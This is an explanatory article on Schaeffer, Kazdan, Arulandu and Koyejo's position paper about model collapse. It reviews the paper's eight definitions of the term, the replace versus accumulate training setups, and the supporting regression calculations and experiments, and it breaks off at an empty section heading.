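# "Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think": the position paper by Schaeffer, Kazdan, Arulandu and Koyejo

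## The paper and the warning it answers

"Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think" is a position paper about the prediction that AI models will get worse as the web fills with the output of earlier models, because developers gather much of their training data from the web. Researchers call this decay model collapse. Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University and Alvan Arulandu of Harvard released the paper in March 2025. They argue that the common account of model collapse rests on a misreading of the evidence. In their view, the term covers eight different phenomena, the most alarming of these appear under training conditions that real developers do not use, and likelier harms get too little attention.

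In a position paper, researchers argue for a view of their field and don't have to present new experiments. This one includes some small numerical simulations, but most of it is a critical reading of existing studies, including a few by its own authors.

### How models come to train on other models

A generative model learns a distribution from data and can then produce new samples from it, such as text or images. A language model learns from sentences, which developers split into tokens (words or parts of words). In an example from the magazine Communications of the ACM, the model learns how often "president" goes with "Obama" and how often with "Trump". It writes by picking tokens that are probable given the ones before.

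Most of this learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers draw the very large datasets for this stage from book collections, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate that public text written by people comes to roughly a quadrillion tokens.

Synthetic data are data that a generative model has produced. Some developers make them on purpose, for example to supplement rare or expensive medical images, while others collect them unintentionally. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used chatbots to write emails, blog posts and poems, and have posted much of this writing online. AI companies kept scraping the web to train their next models, so some of the text they collected came from their existing models.

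Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which Schaeffer and colleagues give as a thousandth of all the words humanity produces. Most of those words never reach a public web page, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of the web is synthetic. Developers can't remove all the synthetic text, because nobody has a fully reliable way to tell it from human text. They may also want to keep some of it if human text runs short. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has predicted that new human text for training will run out between 2026 and 2032.

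The result is a chain in which one model is trained on human writing, the next is trained partly on that model's output, and so on. Each round of fitting a model and sampling new data from it is called a generation.

### The warning

Ilia Shumailov, a computer scientist at Oxford, and his co-authors gave the warning its best-known form. They released a preprint, "The Curse of Recursion", in 2023 and published a revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), in *Nature* on 24 July 2024. In the revised version, they wrote that "indiscriminate use of model-generated content in training causes irreversible defects". By this they meant that the tails, the rare cases in the original distribution, disappear. They reported this loss in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model, and presented it as affecting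 all of them. They also concluded that records of genuine human interaction will become more valuable as machine text spreads.

Rare subjects can disappear because a finite sample may miss them. Suppose one text in a thousand deals with some rare subject, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand texts. The chance that none of them touches the subject is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If the next model trains only on those texts and the subject is missing, neither that model nor any after it has anything to learn the subject from. A subject that appears in one text in ten is at practically no risk, so the losses fall on what was already rare. Real language models generalise from related text and forget less abruptly, but the direction is the same. Yarin Gal, one of Shumailov's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that more and more of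 the tail is forgotten each time a model generates data, while the probable cases take up a growing share.

Gal added that model collapse requires several generations, each dependent on the one before. A network that detects cancer in medical images is not at risk if its developers added synthetic images only once.

The calculation also assumes that the model trains only on those thousand texts. If the original texts stay in the training set, so does the rare subject. Shumailov's group was one of at least six that warned about model collapse in 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues say this early work assumed the harsher case, in which each generation trains only on the output of the one before. They call this setup "replace" and the alternative, in which each generation trains on all the real and synthetic data so far, "accumulate". Much of the dispute is about which setup is more realistic.

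The warning became simpler and more pessimistic as it reached the general public. *Communications of the ACM* summed up the worry as a new model that produces "gibberish", a modern case of garbage in, garbage out. Schaeffer and colleagues take examples of the popular version from *Scientific American* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and complain in their abstract that industry leaders, leading research journals and popular science publications have "prophesied catastrophic societal consequences". They most want to dispel the belief that synthetic data on the internet will make future models useless.

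That differs from the abstract by Shumailov and colleagues, which qualifies its claim with the word "indiscriminate". Gal, one of the *Nature* authors, thought some of the news coverage was exaggerated. He called model collapse an important consideration but no imminent disaster, and thought companies should track how people use their models to avoid training on the models' output. His view of the practical danger is closer to that of Schaeffer and colleagues than readers of the headlines might expect. Schaeffer and colleagues still criticize the research as well as its retelling, because they object to how the early studies were set up.

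### The authors' earlier part in the dispute

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Koyejo had taken a side before they wrote their review, in papers that Arulandu did not co-write. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, April 2024) reported that collapse can be avoided if data accumulate. Koyejo, an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford, was among its fourteen authors. Kazdan joined this line of work with *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* (Kazdan, Dey and colleagues), a 2024 workshop poster whose title states its finding. The same seven people then wrote a longer study, *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which also looked at a setup in which data accumulate but each generation trains on a sample of fixed size. Models did get worse in that setup, though slowly.

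Schaeffer had also published his own comments on the *Nature* paper. He objected that its authors throw away all or most of the earlier data at every generation and keep the dataset the same size, neither of which developers do in practice. Koyejo made the same point more gently to Communications of the ACM. He accepted the theory that language models will quickly fail if synthetic data replace the real data, but said that generated text from the web instead gets mixed in with human text, and the total grows.

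The position paper is a review by parties to the dispute, which affects some parts of it more than others. Its central claim is that a model's error does not grow without limit when synthetic data are added to real data. Schaeffer and colleagues support this mainly with the work of Gerstgrasser's and Kazdan's teams and a proof by Apratim Dey and David Donoho, who belonged to both teams. They also cite one supporting result from outside this group, by Matteo Marchi and colleagues. These ties do not in themselves make the claim doubtful, since others can check the proof and repeat the experiments. The choice of which experiments count as realistic is harder to check, and Schaeffer and colleagues set that standard after three of them had published studies that do well by it.

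Schaeffer, Kazdan and Koyejo have continued to work together. The Stanford AI Lab's list of its researchers' work at a 2026 conference includes two workshop papers they wrote with Donoho and others on how repeated or near-duplicate data affect pretraining (Stanford AI Lab, 2026).

### Publication history

Schaeffer, Kazdan, Arulandu and Koyejo posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 5 March 2025 and revised it on 18 March. That year Koyejo also gave an invited talk of the same title at "Will Synthetic Data Finally Solve the Data Access Problem?", a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

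The paper was not in the separate track for position papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), although people often cite it as part of that conference. The full list in *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), from the computer science bibliography dblp, has no entry for it under any of the four names. The proceedings do contain *Collapse or Thrive*, which has three of the same authors and much the same subject, so the two are easy to confuse.

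The paper reached ICML a year later under a new name. The 2026 programme includes a poster called *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, and ICML's list of position papers gives Schaeffer, Kazdan, Arulandu and Koyejo as its authors. The abstract is identical to the 2025 version. The new title names two faults in the research that the authors think distract from real-world threats, whereas the old one told readers that they had misunderstood a term.

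ICML scheduled their paper for 9 July 2026 in Seoul, from 5:00 to 6:45 p.m. The same session included a position paper by Devon Jarvis and colleagues, who argue that model collapse threatens low-resource communities because it pulls data away from the tails and makes training less efficient.

### The argument in outline

Schaeffer and colleagues begin by arguing that the term "model collapse" is ambiguous. They count eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict, and find that authors shift between them even within a single paper. One researcher may use the term to mean that a model's average error grows without limit, and another to mean that rare cases drop out of its output. A proof that the error stays bounded then seems to refute the second researcher, although it does not address whether rare cases disappear.

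They then try to state the conditions that a study should meet if it is to tell anyone about the future. Here they restrict themselves to the pretraining of frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, on data from the web. They name five trends:

- developers use more and more computing power;
- the datasets grow;
- the quality of the data improves, because developers filter better and because newer models write better text;
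- synthetic data pile up next to the real data, which nobody deletes;
- the share of real data in the total falls.

The last of these fits the authors' argument least well, and they leave open whether the share will eventually approach zero. Their argument depends mainly on the fourth. They point out that the internet is still there after a model finishes training, so the next model's developers can use the old data along with the new.

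The authors then weigh the published results by how well each study meets these five conditions. They call their forecast a "realism-weighted average", but only figuratively, since they assign no numerical weights. A reader who ranked the conditions differently could reach a different forecast from the same studies, as the authors acknowledge when they list alternative views.

Quentin Bertrand and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can remain stable over many generations, but they assumed that the first model was already good and that each later model starts from its predecessor's parameters and so stays close to them. Schaeffer and colleagues give this reassuring result less weight because they know of no frontier model trained this way. They apply the same test to studies that predict disaster. Because those studies measure different things, Schaeffer and colleagues give no single answer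 on whether model collapse is a threat, and their forecast depends on how it is defined.

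## Eight definitions of model collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues arrived at eight definitions by annotating 28 prominent publications on model collapse by hand. They first checked whether each publication contains an explicit definition, either a formula or a precise description in words, stated separately from the results. Then they worked out which definitions the experiments and proofs rely on, stated or not. Many publications contain no explicit definition, and some rely on more than one definition.

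This requires a good deal of judgement, since an annotator has to infer the definition when a publication doesn't state one. Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how they picked the 28 publications or whether more than one person labelled each, and they accept that a critic might dispute the labels. They say there are "at least eight" definitions, so the exact number matters less than the finding that there are several.

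In April 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, including Schaeffer and Koyejo, had already warned that researchers were using "model collapse" for at least four phenomena: error that grows without bound, output that shrinks to one or a few modes, collapse to uniformity, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models. The name comes from the second of these. In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues adapted it from "mode collapse", a failure in which an image generator produces only a limited set of outputs. (They had first called the effect "model dementia", but dropped that name after feedback that it could cause offence.) The name therefore originally suggested narrowing output, but many later researchers have used it for rising error.

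### The definitions and their families

Several of the definitions use population risk, a model's expected loss on real data. For the model f_t at generation t, this is the average of ℓ(f_t(x)) over data x drawn from the real distribution P, where ℓ is the loss function. Tail risk is the same average over rare cases only. Rare cases contribute little to the overall average, so a model can get much worse at them while its population risk hardly changes.

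A mode is a distinct cluster of common cases, such as all the sevens in a collection of handwritten digits. A scaling law describes how a model's loss changes predictably with its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it.

| Definition | Model collapse has occurred if... | Family |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic rise | synthetic data make the population risk rise rapidly and critically | Rising risk |
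| 2. Any rise | the population risk is higher at all than after training on real data alone | Rising risk |
| 3. Unbounded rise | the population risk grows without limit over the generations | Rising risk |
| 4. Vanishing variance | the variance, or diversity, of the output tends to zero and the learned distribution shrinks towards a point | Deformed distribution |
| 5. Changed scaling law | performance no longer improves with more data in the way it does with real data | Less value from more data; also listed under deformed distribution |
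| 6. Lost or merged modes | synthetic data stop the model from learning some modes, or make it blur several together | Deformed distribution |
| 7. Lost tail | the models progressively lose the ability to represent rare cases | Deformed distribution |
| 8. Hallucinated data | the models begin to produce data that the real distribution does not support | Deformed distribution |

The paper's text lists the scaling law twice. This looks like a slip, because the caption of the paper's diagram puts scaling behaviour in a family by itself.

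The three definitions based on rising risk are easy to confuse. If the risk doubles and then levels off, it has risen, but not without bound. Whether the rise was catastrophic is unclear, because researchers often don't define the word. An unbounded rise can also be harmless in practice. Kazdan's team found one in kernel density estimation, a way of smoothing data into a curve, and judged it "so glacial that it doesn't pose a practical concern".

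Schaeffer and colleagues cite Shumailov's team as an example of shifting between definitions within a paper, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the position paper, did the same in an earlier paper. In their mathematical section, they define collapse as error that diverges to infinity, however slowly. In their experiments, they define it as "notably worsening error". When they trained a small image model on accumulating data, its error kept rising slowly, and they wrote that accumulation "significantly slows model collapse", although they wrote in their abstract that accumulation avoids it.

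Schaeffer and colleagues use three published results and a linear regression example in an appendix to show that whether model collapse has occurred depends on the definition.

### The StyleGAN2 dispute

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces. In one experiment, they kept all the photographs at every generation and added a growing pool of synthetic faces from the earlier models. They measured error with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistical features of generated and real images. Schaeffer and colleagues read the graph as showing that this distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

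Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph better fitted the view that accumulating data "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it". According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the two groups disagreed because the first defined collapse as any rise in risk and the second defined it as an unbounded rise.

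That explains most of the dispute, but it simplifies what the first group wrote. They named their result Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, by analogy with mad cow disease, and defined it to mean that the expected distance between the generated and real distributions grows with each generation. A distance that rises and then stays exactly flat does not meet this definition, but one that keeps rising towards a ceiling does, even though it stays bounded. Gerstgrasser's team also noted in a footnote that MAD does not require divergence.

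Whichever definition is used, there is little evidence that the error had stopped rising, because the published curves cover only six or seven generations. Alemohammad's team also measured the quality and diversity of the images separately, and both fell.

The later paper *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating MAD, where performance settles at a level worse than the first model's, from preventing it, where later models are at least as good as the first. If the plateau is real, keeping the photographs mitigated the decline but did not prevent it, a description both groups could accept.

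### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov's team ran the language experiment on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned the pretrained model, meaning they trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. They measured the result in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

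To make the next generation's data, they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times. In one version they kept none of the original data, and in the other they mixed in a random 10 per cent of it at every generation.

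Schaeffer and colleagues report that perplexity rose at first, then fell somewhat and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. They don't mention that this range combines the versions with and without real data. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a ninth-generation perplexity of 53 without real data and 37 with 10 per cent of it, which is about 56 and 9 per cent above the first model's 34. Shumailov and colleagues' own wording is harder to interpret. In both the original paper and the *Nature* version, they write of a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" without real data. Added to 34, that would be an increase of 59 to 82 per cent. The position paper's range is therefore about right, but probably too low for the models that saw no real data.

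Keeping a tenth of the real data seems to have prevented most of the damage, and Shumailov's team call the remaining damage minor. But the models that kept real data also trained for ten passes through their data instead of five, so the improvement may not be due to the real data alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues think this was not model collapse if the term means an unbounded rise, merged modes or a lost tail. In their view, Shumailov's team called it collapse only because later models wrote text that the first model would never have produced, which is the definition based on hallucinated data. For example, by the ninth generation, a continuation of a passage about church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

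The evidence for this was a test in which the first model scored the text of its successors. Over the generations, a few texts became extremely improbable under the first model, but a growing share became very predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the second finding as a sign that the models had not collapsed, whereas Shumailov's team took it as a sign that they had. They write in the *Nature* version that collapse occurs because predictable samples accumulate, and that the output will probably shrink towards a single point in the end. The 2023 version is more cautious and reports "only early signs of model collapse" in fine-tuned models. Since Shumailov's team define early collapse as the loss of the tails, they had grounds for using the term besides hallucinated data.

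The test doesn't show which of these readings is right. A growing share of predictable text suggests that rare material is disappearing, but nobody counted rare subjects directly. The researchers' use of beam search also contributed, because it looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, and so favours common text from the start. Repetition does not explain the decline, because the later models did even worse when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

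### Repeated fitting of a Gaussian

The third case is simple enough to calculate. In the purest form of the "replace" setup, we draw n numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ², estimate the mean and variance from them, draw n new numbers from the fitted distribution, and repeat.

At each generation, the estimated mean moves by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by n. The usual estimate of variance is unbiased, so the variance averaged over runs stays at σ². The steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and after t generations the expected squared error of the mean is tσ²/n, which grows without limit as t increases.

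In a typical run, however, the variance shrinks. Each refit multiplies it by a random factor that is 1 on average, but repeated multiplication pulls the result down. For example, a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n−1), so the variance in a typical run shrinks roughly as exp(−t/(n−1)). The steps of the mean shrink too, and the mean settles. Alemohammad and colleagues also describe the vanishing variance as "stopping the random walk" of the mean.

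The difference is large for n = 100 and t = 1,000:

| | Average over all runs | Typical (median) run |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted variance | σ² | about 0.00004σ² |
| Squared error of the mean | 10σ² | about 0.7σ² |
| Squared error of the standard deviation | about 1.8σ² | about 1σ² |

The averages are so much higher because of rare runs. In about one run in a hundred, the variance ends up above its original value, sometimes enormously, and the mean moves far from its starting point.

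Shumailov's team proved that the expected squared Wasserstein distance between the fitted and the original distribution goes to infinity. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians, its square is the sum of the squared distance between the means and a term for the covariances (the counterpart of the variance in several dimensions). Schaeffer and colleagues use this to show that the expected distance diverges because the mean drifts, not because the variance vanishes or the tails are lost. A reader could easily assume the opposite, because Shumailov's paper defines collapse in terms of tails and modes.

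They are right about the cause, but their formula contains an error. They mark the covariance term as going to 0, which would be correct if the fitted covariance approached the original. Instead it vanishes. With Σ₀ for the original covariance and Σₜ for the fitted one, the term is

Tr(Σₜ + Σ₀ − 2(Σ₀^½ Σₜ Σ₀^½)^½),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the variances along each dimension. If Σₜ goes to 0, only Tr(Σ₀) is left. In one dimension, the term is the squared difference between the two standard deviations, which tends to σ². Averaged over all runs, the limit is twice as high, 2Tr(Σ₀), because the average of Σₜ stays at Σ₀ while the last part of the formula disappears.

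The term stays finite either way, so it can't make the distance diverge, and the argument still holds. But the error hides how much the loss of variance matters in a single run. In the typical run above, that loss adds more to the distance than the drift of the mean does.

### Averages and single runs

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, build on this difference between the average and the typical run. They cite the position paper on the lack of an agreed definition, and argue that researchers should define collapse by what is likely to happen in one chain of models. A developer of language models trains one chain and can't afford to train thousands and average the results.

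They support this with a version of the Gaussian example in which the mean is known and only the variance is estimated. They prove that the expected squared error of the variance goes to infinity, while the probability that the variance is close to zero goes to 1. They also simulated 10,000 runs with n = 100 and an original variance of 1. The variance was 0.05 or less in about 10 per cent of the runs after 100 generations, and in over 70 per cent after 500. Yet the average squared error after 500 generations was above 12,000, because the variance in at least one run had exceeded 10,000. Their formula gives an expected value of about 20,000, so even 10,000 runs did not include enough extreme cases to estimate the average accurately.

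Xu and colleagues therefore say that a model has collapsed if its parameters end up at least some fixed distance from the truth with probability 1, however large the original sample was. This removes the influence of rare, extreme runs, and for the Gaussian it better describes what a developer would see. But they object to population risk partly because real chains are short, and their own definition also lets the number of generations go to infinity. The definition also doesn't separate kinds of failure, because a displaced mean and a lost variance both count as distance from the truth.

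Their argument shows an ambiguity in the eight definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues define population risk as an average over data for one model, but in their Gaussian example they also average over all possible runs. A statement that risk diverges can refer to either average, and in this example the two behave differently.

### The collapse profile

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers describe a "model collapse profile", a record of the ways in which a series of models gets worse, and state which parts of it they studied. They don't propose a single correct definition. Different people have reason to care about different parts of the profile. A search company would suffer most from hallucinated facts, while the loss of the tails could harm marginalised groups most.

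For the OPT-125M models without real data, a profile might list a rise in perplexity of about half before it stabilized, more predictable text, some bizarre text, and no measurement of rare subjects. This is more useful than a yes or no on whether the models collapsed. However, Schaeffer et al. specify no standard measurements or thresholds, so two teams could still produce profiles that nobody can compare. Researchers also still use the broad term. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025), published eight months after the position paper, describes model collapse as the forgetting of rare samples, lower fidelity and reduced diversity combined.

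One could object that this is reasonable because the eight definitions describe stages of a single process. Shumailov's team have always presented model collapse that way. Gizmodo quoted Shumailov as saying that models first lose variance and do worse on minority data, and that in the late stage the model "breaks down fully". This is correct in the simplest mathematical case, where each generation only copies the frequencies in a finite sample. Rare outcomes disappear, and eventually common ones do too, until only one is left. In that case, the lost tail, lost modes and vanishing variance are earlier and later stages of the same process.

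*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) attributes the decline to forgetting alone. It counts any change in a model's predictions after training on its own output as forgetting, and calls this a "tautological explanation". This account is too broad to distinguish a slight change from a ruinous one, as the separate definitions are meant to do.

The early stage also doesn't have to lead to the late one, and in the StyleGAN2 experiment it didn't, if the error really levelled off. Developers can also influence which failure they get. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained models only on synthetic images sampled without any preference for quality, both quality and diversity declined. When they set the generator to favour its most typical images, quality did not decline but diversity fell faster, so measuring quality alone would have missed the problem.

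## What happens when synthetic data is added to real data instead of replacing it

The forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues depends largely on what developers do with old data when they train a new model. If they replace the old data, each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, so no real data remain after the first generation. If they accumulate data, each generation trains on all the real and synthetic data so far. When every model adds as many examples as there were real ones, the real data make up 1/t of the training set at generation t, so their share approaches zero even though none are removed.

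Schaeffer and colleagues reject the scenario in which synthetic data replaces earlier data as unrealistic, because old data stay online. But accumulating all the data may be unrealistic too, since the training set and the computation it requires grow with every generation. Kazdan and colleagues therefore introduced a third scenario, "accumulate-subsample", for developers whose computing power does not keep up with the supply of synthetic text. All examples remain available, but each generation trains on a random sample as large as the original dataset.

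### The regression calculation

Linear regression is simple enough that the effect of training on synthetic data can be calculated exactly. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had done this for the case where new synthetic data replaces the earlier data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the analysis to the case where it is added to the earlier data.

Each example consists of d input numbers x and a label y = x·w* + noise, where w* is the true set of weights and the noise has variance σ². The model estimates w* by least squares from T examples. To make synthetic data, the researchers keep the inputs, compute labels from the fitted weights and add fresh noise of the same variance. They measure excess error, the squared prediction error on real data beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. For the first model, it averages σ²d/(T − d − 1).

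The first fit gives w* + a₁, where a₁ is the error due to noise in the labels. When synthetic data replaces the real data, the second model is fit to labels generated from w* + a₁ and adds its own error a₂, giving w* + a₁ + a₂. After n fits the error is a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ. These errors are independent, so their variances add, and they are equally large on average, so the excess error is n times the first model's.

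Under accumulate, the n-th model trains on n datasets with the same inputs, so least squares returns the average of the weights that each dataset would give alone. The first n − 1 datasets average out to the previous model's weights, and the newest alone would give those weights plus aₙ. Since the newest dataset is 1/n of the total, the weights change by only aₙ/n. The error after n fits is a₁ + a₂/2 + … + aₙ/n, and the excess error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the first model's. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

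| Training data | Excess error after 10 fits (first model = 1) | After 100 fits |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 |
| Replace, with as many examples as accumulate | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| As many examples as accumulate, all real | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |

The second row is a control that Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe suggested. Each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the n-th fit uses n times as much data as the first. The excess error is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit. A larger dataset therefore slows the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if the old data is kept.

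The first error, a₁, never shrinks, because every synthetic dataset includes it. The hundredth model is trained on a hundred times as much data as the first but is worse, whereas the same amount of real data would have removed 99 per cent of the excess error.

The ceiling also requires the new errors to be random. If every generation's output is off by an amount b in the same direction, for instance because developers sample only the more likely outputs, these shifts add up to b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows without limit as n increases. The "glacial" divergence that Kazdan's team found in kernel density estimation is of this type, since smoothing makes each new sample slightly more spread out than the data used to generate it. They report that choosing the smoothing width carefully prevents this divergence.

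### Which definitions count this as collapse

In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues go through their eight definitions for this regression:

| Definition | Accumulate | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic rise | no | yes |
| 2. Any rise | yes | yes |
| 3. Unbounded rise | no | yes |
| 4. Vanishing variance | no | no |
| 5. Changed scaling law | yes | yes |
| 6. Lost or merged modes | no | no |
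| 7. Lost tail | no | no |
| 8. Hallucinated data | no | no |

Even the setup the researchers consider more realistic produces collapse by two of the definitions. The example shows no collapse in variance, modes or tails, but this is weak evidence because its design prevents those losses. The inputs never change, and the researchers always add noise of the true size. If the model also had to estimate the size of the noise, the estimate would shrink towards zero when synthetic data replaces real data, and the example would meet the fourth definition of collapse.

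The appendix also makes accumulating data look worse than it is by giving π²/6 as the limit for the ratio of total squared errors, when the theorem concerns excess error. If the first model's excess error is a tenth of the noise, total error rises from 1.1σ² to about 1.16σ², or by 6 per cent.

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the factor π²/6 holds beyond linear regression, for a large class of statistical models, when each generation has many examples. The class is built on the exponential family, which includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, and it covers logistic regression. They express the result in terms of efficiency, showing that after any number of generations the model is at least as accurate as one trained on 61 per cent of the original real data.

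The proof assumes that the real data follow a distribution of the kind being fitted. For a neural network, it covers at most the last layer, with the earlier layers fixed. Dey and Donoho tested this last-layer case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using image features from four pretrained networks. The test loss still rose when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data, though more slowly than when synthetic data replaced earlier data.

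### Experiments with neural networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories with 470 million tokens. At each generation they trained a new model from scratch for one pass through the data, then had it write as many stories as the original set had. They measured cross-entropy loss (lower is better) on stories like the originals.

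| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By the eighth generation under replace, the largest model was producing words like "possibilitant". When the researchers made the GPT-2 model favour likely words more strongly, its loss under replace reached 5.82 at the fourth generation and 9.85 at the tenth, but stayed at 1.75 under accumulate. The control with a larger, purely synthetic dataset had a loss of 2.18.

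The loss fell when synthetic stories were added to the real ones, whereas the regression predicts a rise. Longer training probably explains part of this, because one pass through four times as many stories takes four times as many training steps. With a fifth of the stories, training the first model for three passes instead of one lowered its loss from 2.56 to 1.99. Accumulating stories for four generations, with one pass each, lowered it only to 2.28. Accumulation still helped the models that made three passes, lowering their loss to 1.87. The table includes no model trained on four times as many original stories, so it can't show how much higher the loss was because the added stories were synthetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the "real" stories, so none of the models trained on human writing.

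The same team trained a diffusion model on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules for eight generations. Its loss jumped at the first synthetic generation under replace and stayed roughly constant under accumulate. The team also trained a small image model on photographs of celebrities, and under replace it eventually generated only a single face. Under accumulate the faces stayed varied, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The model could still represent glasses, since it reproduced them when given a photograph that included them, but it hardly ever generated them unprompted. This looks like the loss of a tail in the setup that is supposed to be safe. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has linked the definitions of model collapse that aren't based on population risk to how data build up over time.

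Kazdan and colleagues tested accumulate on the kinds of model that Shumailov's team had used to demonstrate collapse. For the repeatedly fitted Gaussian, they proved that the average variance under accumulate tends to σ² · sin(π/√n)/(π/√n), whereas under replace the variance vanishes in a typical run. With n = 100 examples per generation, that limit is 98 per cent of the original variance, and the mean's expected squared error levels off at about 0.016σ². They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. Over ten generations, the loss rose under replace and remained stable under accumulate. These models are much larger than the story-generating models, but the experiment tested fine-tuning, whereas the position paper's forecast is about pretraining.

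They tested accumulate-subsample on Gaussian modeling, kernel density estimation, linear regression, instruction fine-tuning and TinyStories. In all five, the loss was higher than under accumulate and lower than under replace. The abstract describes "slow and gradual" degradation, but the body says the loss typically levels off. Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of a simple estimation problem for 100 generations and could not tell whether the error was converging or still slowly rising.

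Schaeffer and colleagues note that this setup lacks a theory, but one can calculate the error for estimating the mean of a distribution with known variance. The average of the whole pool stabilizes much as it does under accumulate, and the random draw adds a constant amount of error. For large samples, the expected squared error levels off at π²/2 − 2 (about 2.9) times the first model's. This supports the view that the error plateaus, though only for a problem far simpler than language.

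### Strong model collapse

Developers who buy more data want a better model, so a stable error is not enough for them. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that, for a form of regression, any fixed share of flawed synthetic data eventually stops additional data from improving the model.

Their main setup has no generations. A model trains once on n examples, of which a share p is synthetic. The real labels follow the true weights w*, while the synthetic labels follow w* + δ, and c² is the average squared difference between the two. Least squares can't tell the two kinds of example apart, so with enough data it settles near their weighted average, w* + pδ. When n is much larger than d, the error is about

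σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrink the first term but not the second. According to the abstract, this can happen when as little as 1 per cent of the data is synthetic, and the later study *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the figure at 0.1 per cent. The formula contains no threshold, but a small share leaves a very low floor because the share is squared. If σ² and c² are both 1, a share of 1 per cent gives a floor of 0.0001, which the first term reaches only at 10,000 examples per input dimension. If the share is 10 per cent, the first term reaches the floor at 100 examples per dimension.

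Dohmatob and colleagues also considered giving synthetic examples less weight. With plenty of data, the best weight tends to zero, which amounts to discarding the synthetic examples. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, progress slowed and then stopped as the synthetic share rose. Synthetic text also slowed improvement in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on children's stories. The researchers expected this model to plateau too, or at least to improve much more slowly, but had not yet observed a plateau.

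This work is compatible with the accumulation results, although Schaeffer and colleagues set the two against each other, using the words "contrary" and "conceptually stronger". Gerstgrasser's team compared later models with the first one, while Dohmatob's team compared a model with what it could have been had all its data been real. In the regression under accumulate, the excess error at 100 fits is only 1.63 times the first model's, but more than 160 times what the same amount of real data would have given. Gerstgrasser's team used the definition based on unbounded risk and Dohmatob's team used the one based on scaling laws, so this is the kind of misunderstanding that the position paper warns about. The position paper's forecast does allow for changed scaling laws.

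The most questionable assumption in *Strong Model Collapse* for predicting the future is that c² stays fixed. If people keep writing, later models can improve on the first, and so can the text those models add to the web. Kazdan's team consider such an influx of real data the most realistic case, although none of the three setups includes it. If the regression is extended so that a share r of every new batch is real, the real data at the n-th fit multiply the error inherited from earlier models by about 1 − r/n. When r is below one half, the excess error then falls roughly as 1/n²ʳ, compared with 1/n for real data alone. It still approaches zero, but when r is 10 per cent, halving it takes about 32 times as much data instead of twice as much. If the synthetic data also have a constant bias, the error levels off above zero again.

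### How much real data is enough

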